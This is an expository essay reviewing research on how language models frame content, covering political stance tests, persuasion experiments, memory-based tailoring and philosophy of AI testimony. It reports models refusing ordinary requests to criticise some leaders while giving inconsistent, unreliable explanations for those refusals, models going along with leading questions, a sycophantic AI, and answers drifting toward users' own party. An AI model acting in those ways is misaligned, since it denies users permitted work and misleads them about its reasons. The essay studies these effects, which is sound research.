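Summaries are convenient for studying a model's own frames because a tester can compare each one with its source. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and every summary positive, negative or neutral. The score is the share of summaries whose label differs from the label of their source:

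| Model | Changed label, product reviews | Changed label, news interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

Summaries of the interviews almost never turned a positive source negative or the reverse. Most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. Llama 3 8B shifted 8.0% of the interviews from neutral to negative and 8.9% from negative to neutral, so it did not make the news more negative overall. With reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Phi-3 Mini made this change in 21.2% of reviews, which explains most of its high score.

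Tone is only a rough measure of framing. If a source blamed a rise in burglary on unemployment and the summary blamed police cuts, both could get the same tone label. The labels are also debatable. In one example, a reviewer praises a tablet's apps, speed and looks, complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and returns it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative. The summary left out the speed and looks, but its tone was arguably right, since the reviewer was disappointed enough to return the tablet. Some of the measured changes are probably labelling mistakes. The four models are also old and much weaker than current assistants, so the percentages can't be applied to summaries written today.

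### Stances in political writing

A larger and more recent test had models write about politics without a source. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, combined 107 political proposals with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, policy briefs and social media captions. They took 97 of the proposals from Swedish voting-advice websites, which match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They wrote three versions of each combination, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Six models received all 24,717 prompts and gave 148,302 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the responses into five classes, from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, with refusals as a sixth.

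For the neutral prompts, Bruinsma and colleagues counted the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts fell into one class:

| Model | Proposals on which the texts were usually wholly in favour | Proposals on which they were usually balanced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2 | 77 |
| Claude | 21 | 31 |
| Gemini | 27 | 43 |
| Mistral | 31 | 22 |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 11 |
| Grok | 50 | 9 |

There was no proposal that any model usually argued against, although the list included ideas from both left and right. The prompts may explain this. One example of a neutral prompt, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already asks for one side. A model that followed such prompts would argue for every proposal, so the table partly measures how readily each model follows a leading request.

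A model's average position on a proposal shows more. Bruinsma and colleagues gave each text between +2 (wholly for) and −2 (wholly against) and left out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly for, 1 mostly for, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, so its score is

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.459

The other five models averaged +0.827. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.922 and the others averaged +0.789. The other models therefore leaned towards both proposals, even though the two point in opposite political directions, which is what we would expect if they were following the request. Grok opposed the first proposal and supported the second, so following the request can't explain its scores. It was also much more favourable than the others to making health and education staff report undocumented migrants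 (+1.216, against an average of −0.034), and it leaned the same way on several proposals about crime and deportation.

No model clearly favoured a party. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Closeness is also hard to interpret. A model that always wrote balanced texts would score 0 on everything, so its distance from a party would depend only on how strongly the party had answered. A party that often chose "agree" over "completely agree" would look closer, whatever it was agreeing with. In a similar American test, according to Bruinsma and colleagues, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. A model can look centrist in one country and left-leaning in another because the parties differ. The team released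 these results before people had finished checking a sample of Gemini's labels.

### Criticism of political leaders

A model can also affect what people read by refusing to write some things. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, reports asking ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of the requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which restrict such criticism, and 14% of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list of places comes from Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want*.

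Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write one against the king of Thailand, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro explained one refusal by citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Such explanations are unreliable, since some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised Trump when asked.

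The Board also asked models whether people should support or protest against each government. Models refused these requests about equally often for both groups of countries, but when they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting if the government was restrictive, often citing safety and legal risk. That framing emphasizes the danger to the protester over the government's conduct. The warning would be sensible for someone living under that government, but much less relevant to a demonstrator in Brisbane, the case that ABC News takes from the report.

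The test used only a few prompts and ten places, and the Oversight Board could not determine why the models behaved this way. The models may have learned the pattern from their training text, or developers may have made them cautious about legal risk.

### What sets the frame?

A frame could enter at any stage from pretraining to the final answer. To find out which, an experimenter has to change one stage and keep the others the same, which is hard with a finished commercial model.

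The first possible source of a model's frames is its training text. Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce common wordings, so if most articles in a language praise a government, the model becomes more likely to praise it in that language. The wording of factual reports can also carry a frame. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents 118 million articles from state media, gives the example of the war in Ukraine. Russian media stress who controls a territory in practice, while Ukrainian media stress who holds it under international law. In several languages with little online text, state media make up a substantial share of that text, up to 17.8% for Uyghur.

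The best evidence on training text comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They showed that articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state appear in the collections used to train models. They then continued pretraining an open-weight model on such articles, and its answers about China's institutions and leaders became more positive. Since the researchers changed only the training text, it must have caused the shift in that model. However, articles concentrated at the end of training could have a stronger effect than the same articles scattered through an ordinary training collection.

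Waight and colleagues also compared countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The finding fits the experiment, but they acknowledge that it is only a correlation. Their tests of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since tested newer models and found that they complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. This shows that the newer models have memorised more of the phrases, which may or may not affect how they answer ordinary questions.

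Language is easier to isolate, because a tester can ask the same model the same question in two languages. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. ABC News reports that ChatGPT replied in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'". The Chinese answer is defensible, just as an answer about whether Orbán is a dictator should explain what "dictator" means. But the definition matters equally in both languages, and the two answers give readers different impressions of how open the question is. The comparison shows that language changes the frame, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the Chinese training text or something developers did later.

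Preference training plausibly affects which frames models use, but there is little direct evidence for this. If judges rank balanced essays above one-sided ones, preference training will make balanced essays more common. This could explain why GPT was balanced on 77 of the 107 Swedish proposals. But Bruinsma and colleagues and the Oversight Board tested only finished models, so they couldn't separate the effects of preference training from those of earlier training. A clean test would give the same prompts to one model before and after preference training.

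Grok shows how hard it is to tell what sets a model's frames. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers on the Swedish study, points out that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be more in line with his own political views, and she sees more of those views in Grok's texts (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, press release, 2026). Musk's statement suggests a motive, but xAI, Grok's developer, could have acted on it by choosing different training text, rewarding different answers or writing different instructions. The researchers sent each prompt on its own through a service for programmers, so the system prompt of Grok's consumer app probably played no part.

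Instructions can change a model's stance. When the Swedish prompts called a proposal a good idea, 83% to 93% of each model's texts argued for it on average. When they called it a bad idea, 97% to 99% argued against it. A similar instruction in a developer's system prompt would probably have a similar effect, but the study tested only instructions in the user's request.

Retrieved documents can also affect how a model frames its answer. Zhou and Zhang's headline experiment gives fairly direct evidence of this: models rated the same event as more severe after reading an emotional headline than after a plain one. NewsGuard found that chatbots cited more left-leaning than right-leaning sites, which could tilt their answers, but it did not measure whether the answers themselves leaned left. A tester could check whether the documents cause a tilt by keeping the question fixed and swapping the documents.

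### Looking for frames inside a model

Experiments on a model's inputs and outputs don't show what happens inside it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, Asghari and Nenno (2025) looked for two frames in the internal activity of Llama 3 8B. Both come from the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that people think of the nation as a family and carry their ideas about parenting into politics. In the "strict father" frame, authorities keep order through discipline, while in the "nurturing parent" frame they care for people and help them develop.

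Asghari and Nenno first gave the model an unfinished sentence about how misbehaviour is handled in one of the frames. The model continued with "punishment" for the strict father and "empathy" for the nurturing parent. They then replaced the frame's name with random noise, so that the model no longer produced the right word, and restored its original internal activity one piece at a time to see which pieces brought the word back. The model processes text in a series of 32 layers. The right word returned when they restored an early layer at the last word of the frame's name, or a later layer at the last word of the prompt. So the model seems to identify the frame from its name and then carry that information to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the next word.

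Next they trained a simple classifier to recognise stories in each frame from the activity in one of the middle layers, which consists of 4,096 numbers for each word or part of a word. Using just one of those numbers, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.81 for the strict father and 0.88 for the nurturing parent on stories it had not seen.

Each group had only about 39 stories, and the researchers held back a fifth of them for the test, so each score rests on roughly 16 stories. The word "father" was in every strict-father story and "discipline" was common, so the number could track those words rather than the frame. Even if it tracks the frame, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it when someone asks about prisons or taxes. Asghari and Nenno suggest trying to strengthen or weaken a frame inside the model, which would be a better test. If turning down the "strict father" number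 made the model write less about punishment in an essay on crime, that would be good evidence that the number affects the frame.

### Frames in the user's question

For frames that come from the user, the facts have to stay the same while the question changes. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, did this with 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated household robotics. In one legal case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal experts had classed it as a question about courts, and the models had to answer questions such as these:

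| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | Yes |
| This is not a courts question, correct? | No |
| Is this a consumer question? | No |
| This is not a consumer question, correct? | Yes |

A model that always answers yes gets half of these right without understanding the case. Other versions added a selective reason, such as the person's unhappiness about the closed shop. Together, the cases produced 54,756 questions. Kim and colleagues put the legal, financial and medical questions to nine freely available models and used GPT-4.1 mini for the robotics questions.

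In the multiple-choice version, the models answered 55% to 62% of neutral questions correctly. When the question named the right option, accuracy rose to between 70% and 90%. When it pointed towards a wrong one, most models did worse than on the neutral question, though two did slightly better. Naming a wrong option lowered accuracy far more than giving a misleading reason without naming one. This suggests that the models were agreeing with a proposed answer more than being misled by one-sided evidence.

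Kim and colleagues also calculated a strict score, which counts a case only if the model gets every version right. All nine models scored 0% on yes-or-no questions. This is less bad than it sounds, because each case had about 63 such questions on average. Even a model that got each one right 95% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get a whole case right only about 4% of the time. The nine models answered between 52% and 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%.

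The multiple-choice results are better for judging whether accuracy predicts stability:

| Model | Average accuracy | Cases with every version right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 60.3% | 30.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 59.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.8% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.4% | 14.2% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 54.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.4% | 1.4% |
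| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 4.6% |

More accurate models were generally more stable, which is almost inevitable because a model can't get every version right without being accurate. But Gemma 3 27B was less than half as stable as Phi-4 despite being nearly as accurate. On the yes-or-no questions, accuracy was almost unrelated to a less strict measure of stability. An accuracy score from one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle another. Kim and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering, and larger commercial models might do better.

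The direction of the effect can also depend on the task. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tested eight small models with positive and negative wordings of stereotypes, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". On multiple-choice questions that didn't give enough information to answer, the models showed about twice as much bias on average when the wording was negative. When the models wrote freely, all eight gave harmful replies more often to the positive wording. Perhaps openly insulting requests are easier to recognise and refuse. The two example sentences are also not strictly equivalent, since a person can be both rational and emotional.

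### Patients' questions about treatments

A patient who has heard that a treatment failed is likely to ask about it differently from one who has heard that it worked. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built 6,614 pairs of questions around this difference, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", with a real treatment and condition in place of X and Y. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both questions in each pair from the same summaries of clinical trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each answer presented the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment.

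Models often answer the same question differently, so Yun and colleagues also asked the positive question twice. Those two answers agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to oppositely worded questions. The wording therefore accounts for about four percentage points of disagreement, and chance variation for about 24.

| Type of exchange | Same question asked twice | Oppositely worded questions |
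|---|---|---|
| Single question | 75.4% agreement | 72.4% agreement |
| Conversation of four messages | 78.4% agreement | 70.7% agreement |

The gap was larger in conversations, in which the simulated patient went on to mention a friend's experience and finally thanked the model for advice it might not have given. For most models, the gap grew as the conversation progressed. Replacing technical terms with plain language did not significantly change the effect.

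Some of the pairs differ in more than wording. "My friend said X worked great for Y" and "My friend said X didn't work for Y" describe different events, although one friend's experience should hardly outweigh several trials. The largest effect came from the "effective" and "ineffective" pair, which adds no such information. "How ineffective is it?" presupposes that the treatment works badly, and a model may accept this, as a person might.

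Answers to oppositely worded questions were still about as similar in overall wording, and shared about as many citations, as two answers to the same question. With either wording, a patient who checked the citations would find real trials from the model's input, and no sign that wording the question differently might have led to a different conclusion. Yun and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, so a model that gave the same wrong answer twice would count as stable.

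### What ChatGPT remembers about a user

Users can also influence a frame without putting it in the question, because some assistants draw on earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports a test of this. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, the centre recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics in a survey that the researchers never shared with ChatGPT, then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts and recorded the replies.

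The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for, and included "How have the tariffs affected the country?" The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). The judges were not shown which setting had produced each answer.

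Repeating the questions let the researchers account for chance variation between answers, as Yun and colleagues had done. They took the average gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without, then subtracted the average gap between two answers without memory. The remainder was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, equivalent to one answer in ten moving by a single point. The effect is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small.

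That figure shows that memory changed the slant, but not in which direction. A second calculation found that with memory on, answers moved slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations, towards the participant's own party. The calculation compared each participant with themselves, so differences between Democrats' and Republicans' questions can't explain the shift.

The judges found that ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation on how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers also found no substantial differences in the sources or tone of the answers, and concluded that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. A user would have trouble noticing this emphasis framing without seeing someone else's answer to the same question.

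The shift may come from ChatGPT tailoring answers to users' jobs and interests rather than flattering them. If ChatGPT has stored the fact that a user grows soybeans, an answer about tariffs that concentrates on farm exports may be more useful to that user. Since people's jobs and interests are related to their politics, such answers could add up to a small partisan slant. The centre could test this by checking whether the slant remains among users who have similar jobs and interests but support different parties.

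The results are preliminary, and the Center for Information Technology Policy warns that the numbers may change. The participants came from five states and used one assistant over four days. The comparison may also understate how much ChatGPT tailors its answers, because models can often see a user's full name and approximate location even when memory is off.

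## Do the frames in generated answers change what readers believe?

A slant that researchers can measure in an answer may not affect readers. The Center for Information Technology Policy measured slant in ChatGPT's answers but did not report whether the slant changed what users believed. Researchers measure an effect on readers by randomly assigning people to different texts and asking for their views afterwards.

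Studies of AI and opinion often mix deliberate persuasion, where someone instructs a model to change people's minds, with false statements the model makes in the process. Both differ from a default slant, which a model adds without being asked. An experiment on framing alone has to compare texts that are all accurate.

### Four versions of the same history

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia and others read ones by GPT-4o. The researchers told GPT-4o to write the default version as a historian and teacher, and gave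 it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt for two other versions. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
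| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing requested | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing requested | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The last column is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual opinions vary. All three differences are statistically significant but small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Karell also called the difference slight, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*.

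The evidence that the default slant influences readers is weaker than the evidence that requested slants do. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any of them. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect. The liberal summaries affected all three groups, while the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives.

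Wikipedia is also not a neutral standard. If its summaries of these events lean slightly conservative, GPT-4o's default could be nearer the middle. Comparing the two requested framings avoids this problem, because the same model wrote both from the same history. Their readers' opinions ended up 0.31 points apart, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. This is good evidence that framing can change opinions without false statements. However, Shu and colleagues measured opinions right after people read the summaries, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

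In another experiment, framing changed how people saw a text but not what they thought about the issue. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested a text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker, after AI systems had passed it on to one another many times. The main arguments survived, but readers rated the result much less balanced than the original (4.46 compared with 6.46 on a seven-point scale). They also gave more weight to safety. Support for hosting the speaker hardly differed between the two versions (4.71 and 4.84), and chance could easily explain the gap. Perhaps readers discounted the text because they could see it was one-sided. If so, a slant they don't notice could affect them more.

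Shopping decisions may be easier to influence. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The university attributes this to positive framing, but a summary is also shorter and easier to read. The figure probably doesn't apply to typical summaries, since most keep the tone of the original.

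### Persuasion with facts

The effects are much larger when a model is instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Models argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The models shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. No other strategy in the study, including storytelling and moral appeals, produced as large a shift as facts and evidence.

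Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Models made an average of 5.6 such claims per conversation, so if the relationship is causal and holds down to zero claims, the claims account for only about 1.7 points of the 9.4-point average effect. The number of claims may therefore be a better explanation for why some strategies were more persuasive than others than for why the conversations persuaded people at all.

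An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Claims tended to be less accurate when the models were more persuasive. For example, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. This may be because a model that has to produce many supporting facts runs out of accurate ones.

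The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and its persuasiveness did not significantly change. This is a weak test, because the increase was only one false claim in every forty. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They corrected the factual errors in AI-written messages by hand before showing them to 1,601 Americans. The messages still moved support for the policies they discussed by 9.7 points on average, although the researchers had chosen little-discussed policies on which people were likely to be persuadable.

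Election studies support the same conclusion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 participants to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

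The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, and in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In the United States, the less accurate side was also less persuasive, though the two groups of voters may differ in how easily they change their minds. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and Hackenburg's, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

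Using a model to argue for one side with mostly true facts is deliberate emphasis framing. But these experiments can't show how much of the effect is due to framing, because participants also learned new things. People who change their minds after learning relevant facts have not necessarily been misled. To isolate the effect of framing, researchers would have to compare these conversations with others that contained just as many accurate facts, chosen from both sides.

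### What readers expect from an AI summary

Many readers start out trusting the text. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) reports that just over a third of 2,000 people surveyed in the UK said they trust AI to produce accurate summaries. Half of those under 35 said so. The EBU wrote that this group "completely trust" AI to do this, but BBC and Ipsos wrote only "trust".

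People are also less careful than they think they should be. In the same survey, 64% instinctively agreed that it is important to watch out for errors in AI content, but only 38% agreed that they would question the information in an AI summary. The BBC and Ipsos found that readers look for dates, figures and named sources as signs that a text is credible. A slanted answer made up of true facts can contain all of these. One participant in a discussion group said, "You don't expect AI to be opinionated".

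Checking the sources would help, but many people don't do it regularly. Of those who had seen AI answers in search results, 50% said they trust the answers and 33% said they always or often click the links, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). Readers who do click may confirm every cited fact and still not learn what the answer left out.

### Do labels and warnings help?

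Telling people that an AI wrote a text does little to change how much it persuades them. Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Although 92% of the participants given a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to persuasion. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the 9.7-point effect by at most about 1.7 points compared with no label.

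Labels work better on images than on text. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labelling AI-generated images reduced belief in what they implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The difference makes sense because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas a written claim, such as a budget figure, can be correct regardless of who or what wrote it.

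Warning people that a model's answers may be meant to persuade them is more promising. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a model set up to change their political views. Before the conversation, some participants read that models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue". Their views changed about 48% less than those of participants who saw no warning. Also telling people which side the model would take made no significant further difference.

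The size of the benefit depends on how the results are averaged. When they are averaged in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, only a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two figures differ so much because the shift varied widely between topics and between the two experiments. The warning helped somewhat by either measure, probably mostly by making readers alert to selective evidence, since their general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

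*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that flattered its users. Detailed labels changed what people thought of the AI, but none made them less susceptible to its advice. A survey that finds lower trust after a warning therefore doesn't prove that the warning protects anyone's beliefs.

Warnings can also make people resist good information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about economic misconceptions they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 to 0.93 points, depending on the warning. These people also argued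 with ChatGPT more, even though it was giving the consensus view among economists. A more neutral notice, that AI systems may have biases which their developers try to correct, had significantly less effect.

In both conversation experiments, the researchers instructed the model to persuade. Nobody has shown that a warning protects readers from a model's default slant. A default slant is also harder to warn about, because readers and developers may not know which way it leans.

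### How much do small effects matter?

On the evidence so far, default framing has only small effects. Even in the American election experiment, the effect was a couple of points, which Rand told Scientific American is "not a huge effect". According to 404 Media, that was still about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. But participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot and knew that it would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. Voters can skip such a conversation as easily as they can skip an advertisement.

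An ordinary answer is also more like a written message than a long debate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by 10.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages, so the size of this gap is uncertain. An answer not designed to persuade would presumably have less effect than either.

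The effects fade, but not completely. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in Hackenburg's study retained 36% to 42% of the original change. About a third of the effect in the election experiments remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. No experiment has tested whether a slight default slant adds up over time in people who consult an assistant every day.

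It is less clear whether AI persuades better than people do. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI and human communicators equally able to change attitudes. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than people in written conversations.

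Even if a generated summary influences a reader no more than a newspaper article does, the effect on a population could be larger, because journalists lean in different directions, while millions of people may get the same default slant from one model. Suppose a population is evenly split on an issue and everyone's opinion shifts the same way by 0.14 standard deviations, the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries. If opinions follow a bell curve, between 5% and 6% of people would move to the other side. In practice the shift would be smaller, because people use different assistants, read other things and forget. To measure how much smaller, researchers could randomly assign people to assistants with different default framings and survey them several months later.

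## Can a text generator be a neutral conduit of knowledge?

People who want an assistant to pass on knowledge without colouring it imagine something like a pipe that carries facts unchanged. The linguist Michael Reddy examined this picture in *The conduit metaphor* (1979). English speakers "put thoughts into words" and "get ideas across", as if words were containers that a speaker fills and a listener empties. Reddy found about 140 such expressions and estimated that they make up 70% of the English vocabulary for talking about communication.

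Reddy thought the pipe picture was wrong, because only sounds and marks travel between people. To show what happens instead, he imagined people in separate walled-off areas who can exchange only rough drawings. Alex, who lives in a forest, makes a wooden rake and sends Bob a drawing of it. Bob's area is full of rocks, so he makes the head out of stone. It is so heavy that he decides it must be for digging up rocks, and he turns it into a two-pronged pickaxe. The drawing reaches Bob undamaged, but he still has to work out what it means from what he has around him. Reddy worried that the pipe picture encourages readers to be passive, since it leaves them nothing to do but unpack the meaning.

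Reddy's example makes communication look harder than it usually is. If a timetable lists a train at 9.15, almost everyone will turn up at the right time, because they know how timetables work. The conduit metaphor does little harm when writer and reader share that much background, but on political questions they often don't.

A language model is even less like a conduit than a human writer is. Copilot repeated Alexandr Vondra's praise of NATO almost word for word but left out his name. Most answers don't have a single source like Vondra, because the model composes new sentences from patterns in the writing of millions of people. A model may be more like a measuring instrument, a witness or a library.

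### A measuring instrument

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell people things, from indicators, which people can learn from by observing them. A visitor who says that it is raining is an informant. If she comes in silently with a dripping umbrella, she is an indicator. A reliable clock is also an indicator. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) suggests that language models might transmit knowledge the way clocks do.

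Neutrality is harder for a language model than for a clock or a thermometer. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the room, while a model's answer about NATO depends on what people have written about NATO and on how the user words the question. A thermometer also measures a single quantity on a scale that everyone accepts. There is no such scale for whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, so someone would have to choose one before any instrument could answer the question.

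### A witness

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people learn by being told, whether in court or in everyday conversation. Most of them think that only people can give it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this view: a witness must intend to tell someone something, must be answerable for whether it is true, and must be someone a listener can trust. Trust here means more than reliance, since a friend who lies about the time betrays you in a way that a stopped clock does not.

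These requirements fit poorly with ordinary experience. Freiman believes his navigation system when it reports a closed road, and he changed his views on affirmative action after talking to ChatGPT. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that a message can count as testimony if a listener reasonably takes it to convey information, even if nobody meant it to. A chatbot's answer seems to qualify, but Lackey separately restricts testimony to persons. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that passengers who learn a machine is speaking still have good grounds to believe the announcements.

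Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that states something, is produced without direct human involvement, and seems to the user to come from a human. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) goes further and argues that people already treat a model's factual statements as testimony. When a model gives 1066 as the date of the Battle of Hastings, people check it or adjust their trust according to the subject, as they would with a person. This behavior is weak evidence, because people also check thermometers and learn which ones to trust.

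### Can a model assert anything, or hold an opinion?

A related dispute is whether language models can assert things, meaning put them forward as true. Bernard Williams tied assertion to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. If models have no beliefs and make no decisions, they can't assert anything in his sense. Whether they have beliefs is disputed, so several philosophers have looked for a test for assertion that doesn't depend on the answer.

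Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. The output must have the function of describing something, and the people who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it for getting things wrong. They think that a model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement, and that one trained further for correctness may pass it but still fails the second. One could object that users can click thumbs-down and developers retrain models in response. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a plausible reply to objections of this kind, which is that people also stop relying on a broken thermometer without sanctioning it.

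Almotahari argues that present-day language models can't make assertions, because assertion requires a kind of cooperation that involves respect for the listener. A cooperative speaker shows this respect by taking the listener's goals into account when deciding what to say, and people who receive it in a shared undertaking owe it in return. Nobody owes the models respect, so they must not show it to their listeners. An opponent could reject the claim that taking someone's goals into account always earns respect in return, since a navigation system takes the driver's destination into account and the driver owes it no respect.

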